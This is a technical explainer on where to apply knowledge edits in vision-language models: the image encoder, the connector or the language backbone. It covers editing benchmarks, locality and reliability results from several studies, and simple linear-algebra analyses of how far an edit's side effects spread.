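# Where to edit a vision-language model: the image encoder, the connector or the language backbone

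## The three parts of a vision-language model and what an edit to each can change

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and text as input and writes text as output. A user can give it a photograph of a building and ask which city the building is in. Most open models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, a connector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, and the language model, called the language backbone, processes them together with the question and writes the answer. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), a study of how information moves through such models, describes this layout as the dominant design.

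Vision-language models make factual mistakes, and retraining a model to remove one mistake is far too expensive. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the attempt to correct one or a few answers with a small change that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. The person editing a text-only language model has to pick a layer, but in a vision-language model they first have to pick one of the three parts, and much of what the edit can do depends on that choice.

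### From the photograph to "Seattle"

Take a photograph of the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, and the question "Which city is this building in?" Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use almost the same example, and their notation puts the whole computation on one line:

g(p(f(x)), h(t(y)))

Here x is the picture and y is the question. The encoder f produces image features, and the connector p turns them into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same width as the backbone's word vectors. t splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and h looks up a vector for each. The backbone g takes both sequences and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model answers correctly if "Seattle" has the highest probability.

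LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, shows how large each part can be. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds it from a CLIP encoder (a network trained to match pictures with captions), a two-layer network as connector, and the language model Vicuna as backbone. The encoder cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the encoder has 24 layers, and a standard transformer of that depth and width has roughly 300 million parameters. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the connector's first layer widens each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers and its second maps those to another 4,096, which takes about 21 million parameters in total. The backbone has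 7 billion parameters in the smaller of the model's two versions. The connector is about 0.3 per cent of that version, and everything the backbone receives about the picture passes through it.

Other models use a larger connector. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name whose connector is a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned query vectors that gather information from the image features. A final linear layer projects the 32 results to the backbone's width, and the model places them in front of the question. The version with the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT backbone has 3.8 billion parameters in total, 107 million of them in the trained connector, which leaves about a billion for the encoder.

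### Layers and token positions

The backbone is a stack of transformer layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which researchers usually number from 0 to 31. At every layer, the model keeps one vector, or state, for each token position. The picture takes up 576 positions and the question a dozen or so. Each layer updates these states in two steps.

The first operation is attention. At each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their states, and adds the result to the current position's state. Only attention moves information between positions. In a decoder-only backbone such as Vicuna, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The image usually comes before the question, so the states at the visual positions are the same whatever the user asks.

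The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next and works on each position separately. It projects the state to a larger width, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back to the original width and adds it to the state. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, *ViCA* (2026) lists a state width of 4,096 and an inner width of 11,008, so the matrix that projects back to the state width holds about 45 million numbers, more than twice as many as the entire connector. Many editing methods change this matrix, treating it as a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under it.

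The model produces its answer from the state at the last position of the prompt. For the model to answer "Seattle", attention has to move information about the tower from the visual positions to that last position. Causal tracing is one way to find the layers where this happens. It deliberately disrupts a run, then restores selected states to see which of them bring the answer back.

### The building's identity and the building's city

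The answer depends on two separate pieces of knowledge. The first, an image-entity binding, links the photograph to the Space Needle. The second, an entity relation, links the Space Needle to Seattle. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write the first as a pair (i, e), an image and an entity, and the second as a triple (e₁, r, e₂), two entities and the relation between them.

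Suppose the model sees a photograph of the Space Needle, is asked which city the building is in, and answers "Toronto". It may have mistaken the building for the CN Tower, which is in Toronto, or it may have recognized the Space Needle but recalled the wrong city. Asking "What is this building called?" with the photograph and "Which city is the Space Needle in?" without it usually distinguishes these errors. If only the name is wrong, the likely fault is the binding between the photograph and the building, whereas if only the city is wrong, it is the relation between the building and its city. The model may also answer both questions correctly but fail the original one because it does not connect the two steps.

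The repair should differ too. After a corrected binding, the model should also answer other questions about the photograph correctly (who designed the tower, when it opened), while text-only facts about the CN Tower and the Space Needle stay unchanged. A corrected relation should apply to every photograph of the Space Needle and to questions asked without a photograph. According to Wu and colleagues, multimodal editing research has mostly addressed the first task, in which an editor receives an image and a new identity for what it shows.

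### Scoring an edit

The standard measures come from *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which also made the first direct comparison of edit sites. M denotes the whole model, θ its parameters before the edit, θ′ its parameters after the edit, and b the new answer. Each score is the share of test cases that meet a condition.

| Measure | Condition | With "Toronto" edited to "Seattle" |
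|---|---|---|
| Reliability | M(x, y; θ′) = b | The same photograph and question |
| Text generality | M(x, y′; θ′) = b | "In what city does this tower stand?" |
| Image generality | M(x′, y; θ′) = b | The same question about a photograph of the tower at night |
| Text locality | M(q; θ′) = M(q; θ) | "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", with no picture |
| Multimodal locality | M(u, q; θ′) = M(u, q; θ) | A question about a photograph of a dog |

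An unchanged answer raises the two locality scores, whether or not it was correct. In the formulas of Cheng and colleagues, the two generality scores also compare the model's own answers, in this case the edited model's answers to the original question and the reworded one. The answer to the original question matches the new answer, b, only where the edit worked. Wu and colleagues score directly against b.

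Reliability scores depend heavily on how a paper counts a match. Cheng and colleagues report both exact matches and the share of correct tokens. When they fine-tuned the last backbone layer of MiniGPT-4, a model with the same kind of encoder and Q-Former as BLIP-2, reliability on visual questions was 0.1 per cent by exact match and 70 per cent by share of correct tokens. Wu and colleagues also count tokens, and score each one with the correct earlier tokens supplied. An unedited LLaVA-1.5 scores 32.4 per cent on reliability by that rule, even though the target names are deliberately false. Basu and colleagues use a third scale, the average probability of the new answer. A reliability of 0.8 in one paper may therefore not be comparable to 80 per cent in another.

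The table also has no row for a question about the pictured thing asked without a picture, such as "Which city is the Space Needle in?" Without the photograph, this isn't a rewording of the original question, but it isn't unrelated either. It would show whether an edit corrected the fact or only changed the model's answers about pictures of one building. A model can therefore score well on all five measures while its text-only knowledge about the pictured thing is wrong.

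### The editors

Six methods account for most of the experiments on these models. Fine-tuning continues ordinary gradient training on the example to be corrected, but updates only a chosen module. MEND trains an auxiliary network in advance to convert the fine-tuning gradient for a new example into a low-rank weight change. Knowledge Editor also trains an auxiliary network, a bidirectional LSTM (an older type of sequence model), to predict the weight change. ROME-style editors solve an equation for the change to one MLP matrix that makes a chosen key return a new value, without taking gradient steps on the weights. SERAC leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. A small classifier checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if it does, a second model answers instead of the original. In-context editing also leaves the weights unchanged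 and puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt.

Only the first four of these edit a site within the three parts. Researchers can apply fine-tuning or MEND to the connector and then to the backbone, and compare the results. SERAC and in-context editing work from outside the three parts, and their scores are mainly a reference point.

### What follows from the wiring

When a question comes without a picture, the expression above reduces to g(h(t(y))), which does not include the encoder or the connector. An edit to either part therefore cannot change any token of a text-only answer.

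Editing only the connector cannot correct facts stored in the backbone, because it leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. If the model places the Space Needle in Toronto, fine-tuning the connector may still make it answer "Seattle" when shown a photograph, since a large enough change to the visual tokens can push the backbone towards almost any word. The model will still answer "Toronto" when asked in plain text. A backbone edit can correct or damage both answers.

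An experiment by Wu and colleagues tests this argument on four models. They fine-tuned one module on the visual side and, separately, the MLP of the last backbone layer, and measured locality each time.

| Model | Visual-side module | Text locality, visual-side edit | Text locality, backbone edit | Multimodal locality, visual-side edit | Multimodal locality, backbone edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
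| LLaVA-1.5 | Connector | 100.0 | 59.3 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 100.0 | 83.2 | 19.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Last MLP of the encoder | 100.0 | 60.8 | 4.0 | 26.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Encoder | 100.0 | 57.5 | 11.8 | 41.1 |

The architecture guarantees the column of hundreds, so it is not really a finding about these models, and any other number would have indicated a bug in the code. Cheng and colleagues obtained the same 100 in 2023 after fine-tuning the visual side of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The backbone column is informative because the architecture does not determine how much damage a backbone edit does.

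Wu and colleagues also tested whether an edit about a picture changes the model's text-only answers about the picture's subject, which the five standard measures don't cover. In one case, the edit tells the model that a photograph of the actor Jack Webb shows Joseph Cotten, and the test question, with no picture, is "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" Over all such cases, the text-only answers of the unedited LLaVA-1.5 matched the false new name at a rate of 26.1 per cent by token count. The rate was still 26.1 per cent after the connector edit but rose to 99.1 per cent after the backbone edit.

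Other pictures have no such protection, because every picture passes through the same encoder and connector. A change made for the Space Needle also applies to dogs and street signs, and the low multimodal locality in the table shows how much this can disturb other pictures. The last two columns are not enough to conclude that visual-side edits disturb other pictures more than backbone edits do, because the two edits used the same number of gradient steps and the same learning rate only on LLaVA-1.5. On Qwen-VL, the visual-side edit ran for 25 steps and the backbone edit for two, and the visual-side learning rate was twenty times as high.

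Each part can use only what the part before it passes on, which also limits what an edit can change. If the encoder produced identical features for two towers, no edit to the connector or the backbone could make the model name them differently. Real features are never quite identical, but the more similar they are, the harder it is to change the model's answer for one tower without changing its answer for the other. A Q-Former connector also compresses the encoder's output. With the smaller of BLIP-2's two encoders, it takes in 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each and outputs 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers, and the backbone cannot recover any information the Q-Former discards.

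LLaVA's connector has a different restriction. It applies the same two matrices to each of the 576 patch vectors separately, so it can't combine information from the patches showing the Space Needle's saucer and those showing its legs. Any recognition that depends on several patches must happen in the encoder before it or the backbone after it. An edit to this connector can change how it passes the Space Needle's features to the backbone, but can't make it combine features from different patches.

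Some models depart from the simple chain. In one older family, Basu and colleagues note, extra cross-attention layers feed the encoder's output into each layer of the language model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a more recent model, Qwen3-VL, in which a set of connector layers called DeepStack injects visual information into intermediate backbone layers. The argument about text-only questions still holds for both designs, because the extra paths carry nothing when there is no picture. But not all visual information enters the backbone at its input, so the backbone's layers can't be simply divided into those before and those after the picture arrives.

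### Visual positions and text positions in the backbone

Choosing to edit the backbone does not fully specify an edit. A backbone layer applies the same weights at every position, to image patches and text tokens alike, so a change to those weights takes effect everywhere. The strength of the effect at each position depends on the hidden state there, and for a ROME-style edit one can calculate it.

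In the version that Basu and colleagues built for LLaVA, the key k is the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix W at the last token of the phrase referring to the picture ("this building"), and v is an output that makes "Seattle" likely. They look for a new matrix that sends k close to v without moving far from W, with a constant λ that sets how much movement costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

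W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k + λ)

The method computes the edit at one text position, but the edit can also change the output at other positions. At a position with key k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k·k′) / (k·k + λ). If k′ is orthogonal to k, the shift is zero. If the two vectors overlap, the output moves partly towards "Seattle", whether the position belongs to another photograph or to a question with no photograph.

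An edit to the language backbone can be limited to inputs that include an image. Instead of permanently changing shared weights, a method can add a correction to the hidden states at chosen token positions while the model runs, or apply changed weights only at those positions. If the edit acts only at visual-token positions, it has no effect when a question comes without an image. Like an edit to the connector, it therefore cannot change text-only answers, so it can neither damage nor correct them.

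By contrast, a correction that acts only at text-token positions leaves all visual-token states unchanged at every layer, because the picture comes before the text and attention in a decoder-only backbone never draws on later positions. The correction changes how the model processes the question and what it retrieves from there on. Unless the method also checks for a picture, it can again affect text-only questions.

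The depth of the edited layer also matters. No attention step follows the last layer's MLP to carry information from the visual positions to the end of the prompt, so a change to the visual-token states in that MLP cannot affect the answer. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the MLP of layer 31, the last layer, training could lower its error only through the text positions that produce the answer. The same weights produce the answers to text-only questions, which makes a text locality of 59.3 on LLaVA-1.5 much less surprising.

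## Connector edits against language-model edits in the first direct comparison

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues introduced multimodal model editing and a benchmark for it, MMEdit, which they used to test which part of a vision-language model is easier to edit. They concluded that editing the "vision module" is harder than editing the language module. They supported this with a number from one editor, MEND, and later revised that number heavily. Most of their own fine-tuning results suggest the opposite.

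### What they edited

MMEdit has two tasks. In visual question answering (VQA), each case is a picture, a question and the answer the model should give after the edit. In captioning, the target is a description of the picture. Both unedited models score zero by exact match on both tasks, so every edit starts from an output that differs from the target. To test image generality, the benchmark uses new pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model, generated from captions.

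The two models were BLIP-2 with an OPT backbone and MiniGPT-4, which has 7.3 billion parameters. MiniGPT-4 passes the output of its Q-Former through one more linear layer, called llama_proj, into the language model Vicuna. Cheng and colleagues compared editing sites using MEND, Knowledge Editor and fine-tuning, because these three methods let the user choose which weights to change.

The "vision module" was the Q-Former on BLIP-2 and llama_proj on MiniGPT-4, both of which belong to the connector. *MMKE-Bench* (2025), a later editing benchmark, more accurately calls the Q-Former an alignment module that links the vision encoder to the language model. This comparison did not edit either model's image encoder, so it provides no evidence on how hard an encoder is to edit. The rows labelled "vision block" in the paper's main results also provide none, because the fine-tuned module was again the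 Q-Former.

The two sites also differ in size. BLIP-2's connector has 107 million parameters, more than the roughly 80 million in a single layer of its OPT backbone. On MiniGPT-4, llama_proj maps vectors of 768 numbers to vectors of 4,096, which takes about 3.1 million weights, far fewer than the roughly 200 million in one Vicuna layer. (The paper mentions editing the "last few layers" of llama_proj, but it also describes MiniGPT-4 as having a single projection layer.) If a connector edit did worse on MiniGPT-4, the small number of trainable weights could be part of the reason.

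### The MEND result and its revision

In the text of the third preprint version, MEND reached a reliability of 92.6 per cent on BLIP-2 when it edited the language module and 14.1 per cent when it edited the Q-Former, which is the connector. In the last version, the figures are 99.4 and 65.2 per cent. The gap shrank from 78.5 points to 34.2, mainly because the connector's figure rose. Both versions include the conclusion that the vision module is harder to edit.

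A change in scoring method can't account for this. The final results list MEND on BLIP-2 at 99.40 by share of correct tokens and 98.51 by exact match, so the 99.4 is a share of correct tokens, and the 65.2 presumably is too. If the old 92.6 had been an exact-match score and nothing else had changed, the final exact-match score would also be 92.6, not 98.51. For short answers on BLIP-2, the two measures also differ by less than a point for MEND and for fine-tuning at either site, so switching between them would hardly lift a score from 14.1 to 65.2.

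Something in the experiment or its evaluation must therefore have changed, perhaps the code, the training run or the test cases. The conference paper by Cheng and colleagues also exists in two versions, and its page in the publisher's archive gives no reason for the revision. Without an explanation, the later figures are the ones to use, but a result that moved by fifty points between versions needs an independent rerun before anyone relies on its exact size. The early version suggested that MEND almost always fails on a connector. In the final version, its connector edits are still weaker than its language-model edits, but they get about two tokens in three right.

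### Fine-tuning gives a different ranking

The fine-tuning rows of the final version compare the Q-Former with the last backbone layer on both models and both tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned part | Reliability, exact match | Reliability, share of tokens | Text generality, exact match | Text locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, VQA | Q-Former | 60.56 | 60.98 | 49.79 | 100.0 | 8.47 |
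| BLIP-2, VQA | Last backbone layer | 57.66 | 57.97 | 46.70 | 21.67 | 3.06 |
| BLIP-2, captions | Q-Former | 18.94 | 79.30 | 5.86 | 100.0 | 8.40 |
| BLIP-2, captions | Last backbone layer | 16.60 | 61.08 | 3.50 | 24.96 | 7.12 |
| MiniGPT-4, VQA | Q-Former | 36.3 | 72.52 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 9.29 |
| MiniGPT-4, VQA | Last backbone layer | 0.10 | 70.08 | 0.00 | 72.60 | 15.75 |
| MiniGPT-4, captions | Q-Former | 3.10 | 60.77 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 8.56 |
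| MiniGPT-4, captions | Last backbone layer | 0.00 | 65.41 | 0.00 | 53.50 | 12.68 |

The connector edit is more reliable by exact match in all four comparisons. By share of tokens correct, it is ahead in three and behind on MiniGPT-4's captions. Most of the margins are small. On MiniGPT-4's visual questions, the gap is 36 points by exact match but only 2.4 points when the same outputs are scored by token. Fine-tuning the last layer evidently got most of the tokens right but missed at least one in nearly every answer.

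The text generality test gives reason for caution about that 36.3, because the edited MiniGPT-4 gave the exact new answer to only 0.3 per cent of reworded questions. The Q-Former reads only the picture, so it produces the same visual tokens under both wordings. The new answer was therefore lost in the backbone, which processed those altered tokens with a different question. On BLIP-2, the exact-match score after rewording is about four-fifths of its original value, whichever site is edited.

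The Q-Former edit has a text locality of 100 because text-only inputs bypass the Q-Former, so multimodal locality is the more informative measure. By that measure, the Q-Former edit did less damage than the language-model edit to answers about other pictures on BLIP-2, but more on MiniGPT-4. All eight multimodal values are very low. Even the highest, 15.75, means that roughly five out of six answers about unrelated pictures changed.

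Cheng and colleagues trained the Q-Former for up to 40,000 iterations and the last layer for up to 20,000, with the same optimizer and learning rate. The longer training may partly explain the connector's small lead. They also describe tuning the Q-Former to overfit the editing dataset, which, with limits that high, suggests one long run over many examples rather than a few steps to correct a single answer.

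Even so, the fine-tuning rows help to explain the MEND result. On BLIP-2's visual questions, fine-tuning the Q-Former gets 61.0 per cent of tokens right and MEND gets 65.2, assuming MEND's figure uses the same scale. In the backbone, fine-tuning gets 58.0 and MEND 99.4. The gap between sites is large under MEND because MEND does much better than fine-tuning in the backbone but only slightly better in the connector.

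MEND also caused fewer side effects in the backbone than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning the last layer of BLIP-2 left text locality at 21.67 and multimodal locality at 3.06, while MEND kept them at 99.94 and 96.65. Switching editors in the backbone therefore changed the outcome far more than moving fine-tuning between the connector and the backbone.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the weak fine-tuning results to the need for the Q-Former and OPT to work together, which means that tuning only one of them may miss what the task needs. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because MEND also changed only one module, the language module, and corrected 98.5 per cent of the answers exactly.

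### Does it matter that a connector edit only changes the input?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gap between sites comes from the architecture, because an edit to the last layer of the language model changes the output directly, while an edit to the vision module changes only the language model's input and so has less effect. They add that a vision-language model may store knowledge from different modalities in separate parameters, and that the language model has most of the parameters.

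The second point explains little by itself, because neither edit uses everything surrounding its module. Fine-tuning on BLIP-2 updated one OPT layer, which is smaller than the Q-Former. Causal tracing can test where a model retrieves its facts. The first point is wrong as a claim about what is possible, as results in the same paper show.

In-context editing adds to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. On visual questions, its exact-match reliability was 99.71 per cent on BLIP-2 and 100 per cent on MiniGPT-4, higher than MEND's on both. A backbone will readily change its answer in response to its input.

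A connector could in principle state the answer in words, as a prompt can, because the visual tokens it outputs are vectors in the same space as word vectors. MiniGPT-4 has 32 visual tokens, so its connector could output the word vectors of "This building is in Seattle" and fill the remaining positions with padding. The backbone would then receive that sentence where it normally receives the picture.

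Even llama_proj, the smallest site in the comparison, is large enough to do this for one picture. Write q₁ to q₃₂ for the Q-Former's outputs and P for the projection matrix, leaving out the bias. The edit needs a matrix with

P′qᵢ = zᵢ for i = 1, …, 32

where z₁ to z₃₂ are the desired visual tokens. Each qᵢ has 768 numbers. As long as the 32 vectors are linearly independent, which 768 dimensions leave plenty of room for, a solution exists for any choice of targets. The connector's capacity therefore doesn't stop it from producing "Seattle" for one photograph. The difficulty is in finding such a change with a small update, and in keeping it from spreading to other photographs.

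A gradient step shows both problems. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the new answer's log-probability with respect to visual token i. A step of size ε changes the projection by

ΔP = ε Σᵢ gᵢqᵢᵀ

and moves visual token j by ε Σᵢ gᵢ(qᵢ·qⱼ). If the step is small enough, the new answer becomes more likely. But the gradient describes the backbone's response only near the original visual tokens. Once they have moved some distance, their effect passes through dozens of layers of attention and nonlinear functions, and the old gradient may no longer point in a useful direction.

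The path from an edit to the output is much shorter in the last backbone layer, where only a normalization step and the output matrix follow. Let u be the output vector for "Seattle" and k the vector entering the second matrix of the layer's MLP at the last position. Adding c·ukᵀ to that matrix moves the final state by c(k·k)u, directly towards "Seattle", so a single large update can work well here.

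This difference would affect MEND more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recomputes the gradient after each step and can follow a curved path, whereas MEND takes one gradient, transforms it and applies the result once. That would fit the results on BLIP-2, where MEND greatly outperforms fine-tuning in the backbone but barely outperforms it in the connector. This explanation is a conjecture, since Cheng and colleagues did not vary the number of steps at each site.

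The other possible cause is MEND's training. The auxiliary network learns to make an edit succeed and to leave unrelated outputs unchanged. The second goal may be much more restrictive in a connector, because all pictures pass through it. For a second photograph with Q-Former outputs r₁ to r₃₂, the gradient step above moves visual token j by ε Σᵢ gᵢ(qᵢ·rⱼ). The Q-Former uses the same 32 queries for every picture. If its outputs for different pictures are partly similar, a change strong enough to correct one answer will also move the visual tokens of many other pictures. An editor trained to avoid this would have to make weaker edits, which would reduce its reliability.

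Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and its results show that connector edits can have a very large effect. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2's Q-Former, more than 90 per cent of the model's answers about unrelated pictures changed, when they should have stayed the same.

To separate the two causes, one could run the same editor at both sites over a range of step sizes and plot reliability against multimodal locality. If the connector edit is less reliable than the language-model edit even with no limit on how much it changes the model's answers about other pictures, the cause is probably the long path through the backbone. If the two are equally reliable under that condition, the cause is that all pictures share one connector.

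The choice of test pictures would matter in such an experiment. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) reports that locality tests have used only pictures with low similarity to the edited one, and that edited models fail on pictures with high similarity. MEND's multimodal locality of 96.65 is therefore weak evidence that an edit about the Space Needle would leave answers about a photograph of the CN Tower unchanged. Similar pictures should also have the most strongly overlapping features, so by the formula above a connector edit would disturb them most, and the usual tests would miss its worst side effects.

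### Later results on the same question

*DualEdit* (2025), which proposes its own editor for vision-language models, reports nearly equal reliability in its baseline table for fine-tuning the visual side (24.01) and the language side (24.86). Both figures are far below the 60.98 and 57.97 that Cheng and colleagues report for BLIP-2's visual questions in the final version of their paper, though those two are also close to each other.

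That agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the MMEdit results changed so much between versions that the low values in *DualEdit* could have been carried over from an early one. In that case they would not be independent confirmation. If they come from new runs, the training settings or the scoring must explain the difference of more than thirty points in level, and either could easily hide or create a one-point gap between editing sites.

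Wu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on LLaVA-1.5, where both edits followed the same schedule. There the connector edit harmed the model's performance on other pictures somewhat more than the backbone edit did, as it had on MiniGPT-4 in 2023.

The 2023 models are also still in use. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) tests its method on BLIP-2 with OPT, citing the precedent of Cheng and colleagues, as well as on LLaVA. Results from the two can't simply be pooled to rank the connector against the backbone, because BLIP-2's Q-Former can combine information from the whole picture and LLaVA-1.5's connector can't. An error that depends on how several patches fit together may therefore be correctable in the Q-Former but not by a well-contained edit to LLaVA's connector.

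## Updating the image encoder and returning it to the model

The 2023 comparison by Cheng and colleagues edited connectors, so it did not show what happens when the image encoder itself is changed. The most detailed evidence on that comes from research on continual learning, in which a model learns from new data in stages without losing earlier abilities. In *Imperfect Vision Encoders* (2024), Panos, Aljundi and colleagues took the CLIP encoder out of a vision-language model, trained it on a kind of picture the model often misread, and put it back. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), by the same four authors, extended the tests to ten datasets. (It cites the 2023 result as severe forgetting in "vision encoders", although the edited modules were connectors.) The updated encoders recognized the difficult pictures much better, and most other abilities survived,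 but one fell sharply.

### Pictures on which the encoder is at fault

The main test set consists of frames from home videos of elderly people doing everyday activities such as washing dishes. The videos come from a mounted camera with fairly low resolution, and the faces are blurred. For comparison, Panos and colleagues used the image generator DALL·E 2 to make clear pictures of the same activities. Each question has five possible answers.

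The unedited LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.1 per cent of the questions correctly on the generated pictures but only 53.1 per cent on the camera frames. It can evidently recognise and name the activities, so the look of the frames probably explains most of the gap. This comparison is useful before editing an encoder because it separates a visual problem from missing knowledge.

Panos and colleagues then trained on about 10,000 frames, changing either the encoder or the language backbone together with the connector. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

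| Model | Part trained | Camera frames | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Backbone and connector | 82.3 | 86.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Encoder | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 53.1 | 91.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Backbone and connector | 73.3 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Encoder | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Updating the encoder scores higher than updating the backbone on both models, by 3.7 and 2.2 points. The lead is modest, since the backbone update gained about 20 points even with the old, poor features. It also depends on how the encoder is trained. With the selective method described below, MiniGPT-v2 reached 83.1 per cent on the camera frames, less than a point above its score with the backbone update.

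### Choosing the weights and the loss

Panos and colleagues call their method LoRSU, short for Low-Rank Adaptation with Structured Updates. It needs pictures with captions, such as "The person in this image is washing dishes". CLIP turns each picture into a vector uᵢ and each caption into a vector tᵢ, and the training loss is the contrastive one that CLIP was first trained with. For a batch of N pairs, its picture-to-caption half is

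L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as each picture moves closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The language backbone plays no part, so no gradient passes through it.

LoRSU uses the gradient of this loss to select which weights to train. Every encoder layer has 16 attention heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The method scores each head by summing the squared gradients of the weights in its three matrices, then trains only the two heads with the highest scores. It updates them through low-rank matrices, which keeps the number of trainable values small. In the first matrix of the layer's MLP, it trains the 10 per cent of weights with the largest squared gradients and freezes the rest.

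This choice preserves as much of the gradient's squared length as possible for a given number of weights. The score therefore measures how much a weight matters to the new pictures, but not how much other pictures depend on it. LoRSU doesn't train on older examples that might reveal this dependence.

The updated encoder then replaces the original in the model, while the connector and backbone stay unchanged. The connector was trained on the old features and isn't retrained on the new ones. The contrastive loss doesn't ensure that the new features suit the connector either, because it scores one summary vector per image, while LLaVA's connector receives a vector for every patch. The swap presumably works because the update is small.

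A variant replaces the contrastive loss with the usual language-model loss on the correct answer. The gradient then runs back from the answer through the frozen backbone and connector to the encoder, so training adjusts the encoder to suit this particular backbone. This requires about 25 times as much computation.

### Gains on the target and losses elsewhere

The few-shot experiments on LLaVA-1.5 are closer to editing than training on 10,000 frames is. Panos and colleagues divided each dataset into five sessions, usually with different classes in each, and did not reuse earlier examples. The table gives results after the last session, with up to 50 pictures per class. In each cell, the number before the slash is the change in accuracy on the dataset used for training, and the number after it is the average change on the other datasets, both in percentage points.

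| Training data | Backbone only | Encoder, contrastive loss | Encoder, answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | −0.7 / −0.3 | +9.7 / −1.3 | +6.9 / −0.4 |
| Home activities | +9.9 / 0.0 | +19.1 / −0.4 | +22.0 / −1.1 |
| Animals in misleading settings | −1.8 / −0.7 | +1.3 / −0.5 | +1.0 / −3.4 |
| Aircraft types | +4.6 / +0.4 | +8.2 / −0.7 | +8.9 / −0.4 |
| Satellite images | +1.0 / +0.2 | +7.0 / +0.2 | −0.7 / −0.5 |
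| Spatial relations | +21.9 / +1.0 | +2.3 / −0.3 | +23.4 / −3.6 |
| Hateful memes | +10.2 / −2.1 | +0.3 / +0.2 | +12.2 / +0.2 |
| Scientific figures | −2.4 / +0.6 | +0.3 / −0.1 | +0.3 / +0.1 |

With the contrastive loss, the encoder update beats the backbone update on all five recognition datasets (the first five rows). On spatial relations and memes, the encoder update barely helps, while the backbone update helps a lot. These results suggest, but don't establish, that perception can be repaired in the encoder and reasoning only in the backbone.

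The last column contradicts that, because training the encoder on the answer loss with the backbone frozen gains as much on spatial relations and memes as training the backbone does. The weak result in the middle column therefore comes from the loss, not the edit site. The accuracy figures don't show what the encoder learned, though. The spatial task is to judge whether a caption is true or false, and the unedited model got 51.5 per cent right, about what guessing would give. Training may have made the encoder better at extracting spatial relations, or it may have taught the encoder to produce visual tokens that push the backbone towards better true-or-false answers.

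The size of the gain on home activities also depends on the number of trained heads and the rank of the low-rank matrices. Panos and colleagues chose two heads and rank 64, which gave the 19-point gain. Every other setting they list gave a gain of 11 to 16 points.

An average can also hide a large loss on one kind of picture. After the traffic-sign update with the contrastive loss, accuracy on traffic signs rose from 75.6 to 85.3 per cent, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 76.1 to 61.4 per cent. The other eight datasets together gained slightly, so the average change was only −1.3 points. Even with five pictures per traffic sign, satellite accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent.

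Training the encoder less selectively did far more harm. When Panos and colleagues trained every encoder weight on the 50-picture traffic-sign set, accuracy on satellite images fell to 23.5 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five answers. Accuracy on traffic signs rose by only 3.4 percentage points.

### Two pictures with a cosine of 0.8

A small linear example shows how a lesson about one kind of picture can reach another. Let x₁ be the features of a Space Needle photograph as they enter one linear layer of the encoder, and let x₂ be the features of a CN Tower photograph. Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8, for instance x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose an editor wants to move the layer's output for the Space Needle by a vector d. The smallest change to the layer's matrix that does this has rank one:

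ΔW = d x₁ᵀ

The edit was meant only for the Space Needle, whose output moves by d(x₁·x₁) = d, but it also moves the CN Tower's output by d(x₁·x₂) = 0.8d.

An encoder edit, like a connector edit, leaves text-only answers unchanged. All its side effects are on answers about other images, so the main risk is poor multimodal locality.

The editor can protect the CN Tower by replacing x₁ᵀ with rᵀ, where r = (1, −4/3). Then r·x₁ = 1 and r·x₂ = 0, so of the two pictures only the Space Needle moves. But the change to the matrix is now 1.67 times as large, and protecting known pictures this way may disturb others the editor didn't consider. A third picture with features (0.8, −0.6), which would have moved by 0.8d under the first edit, now moves by 1.6d, further than the Space Needle.

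The example is simplified. A real encoder has many patch vectors per picture and many layers, with attention and nonlinear functions between them, so two pictures have no single cosine and a shift can grow or shrink before it reaches the connector. LoRSU's masks also change the calculation, because only the inputs attached to trained weights contribute to the overlap. Even a large shift may not change the answer for a picture the model recognizes with confidence, though a small one may if the picture is near the boundary between two answers, so a shift of 0.8d doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of a changed answer.

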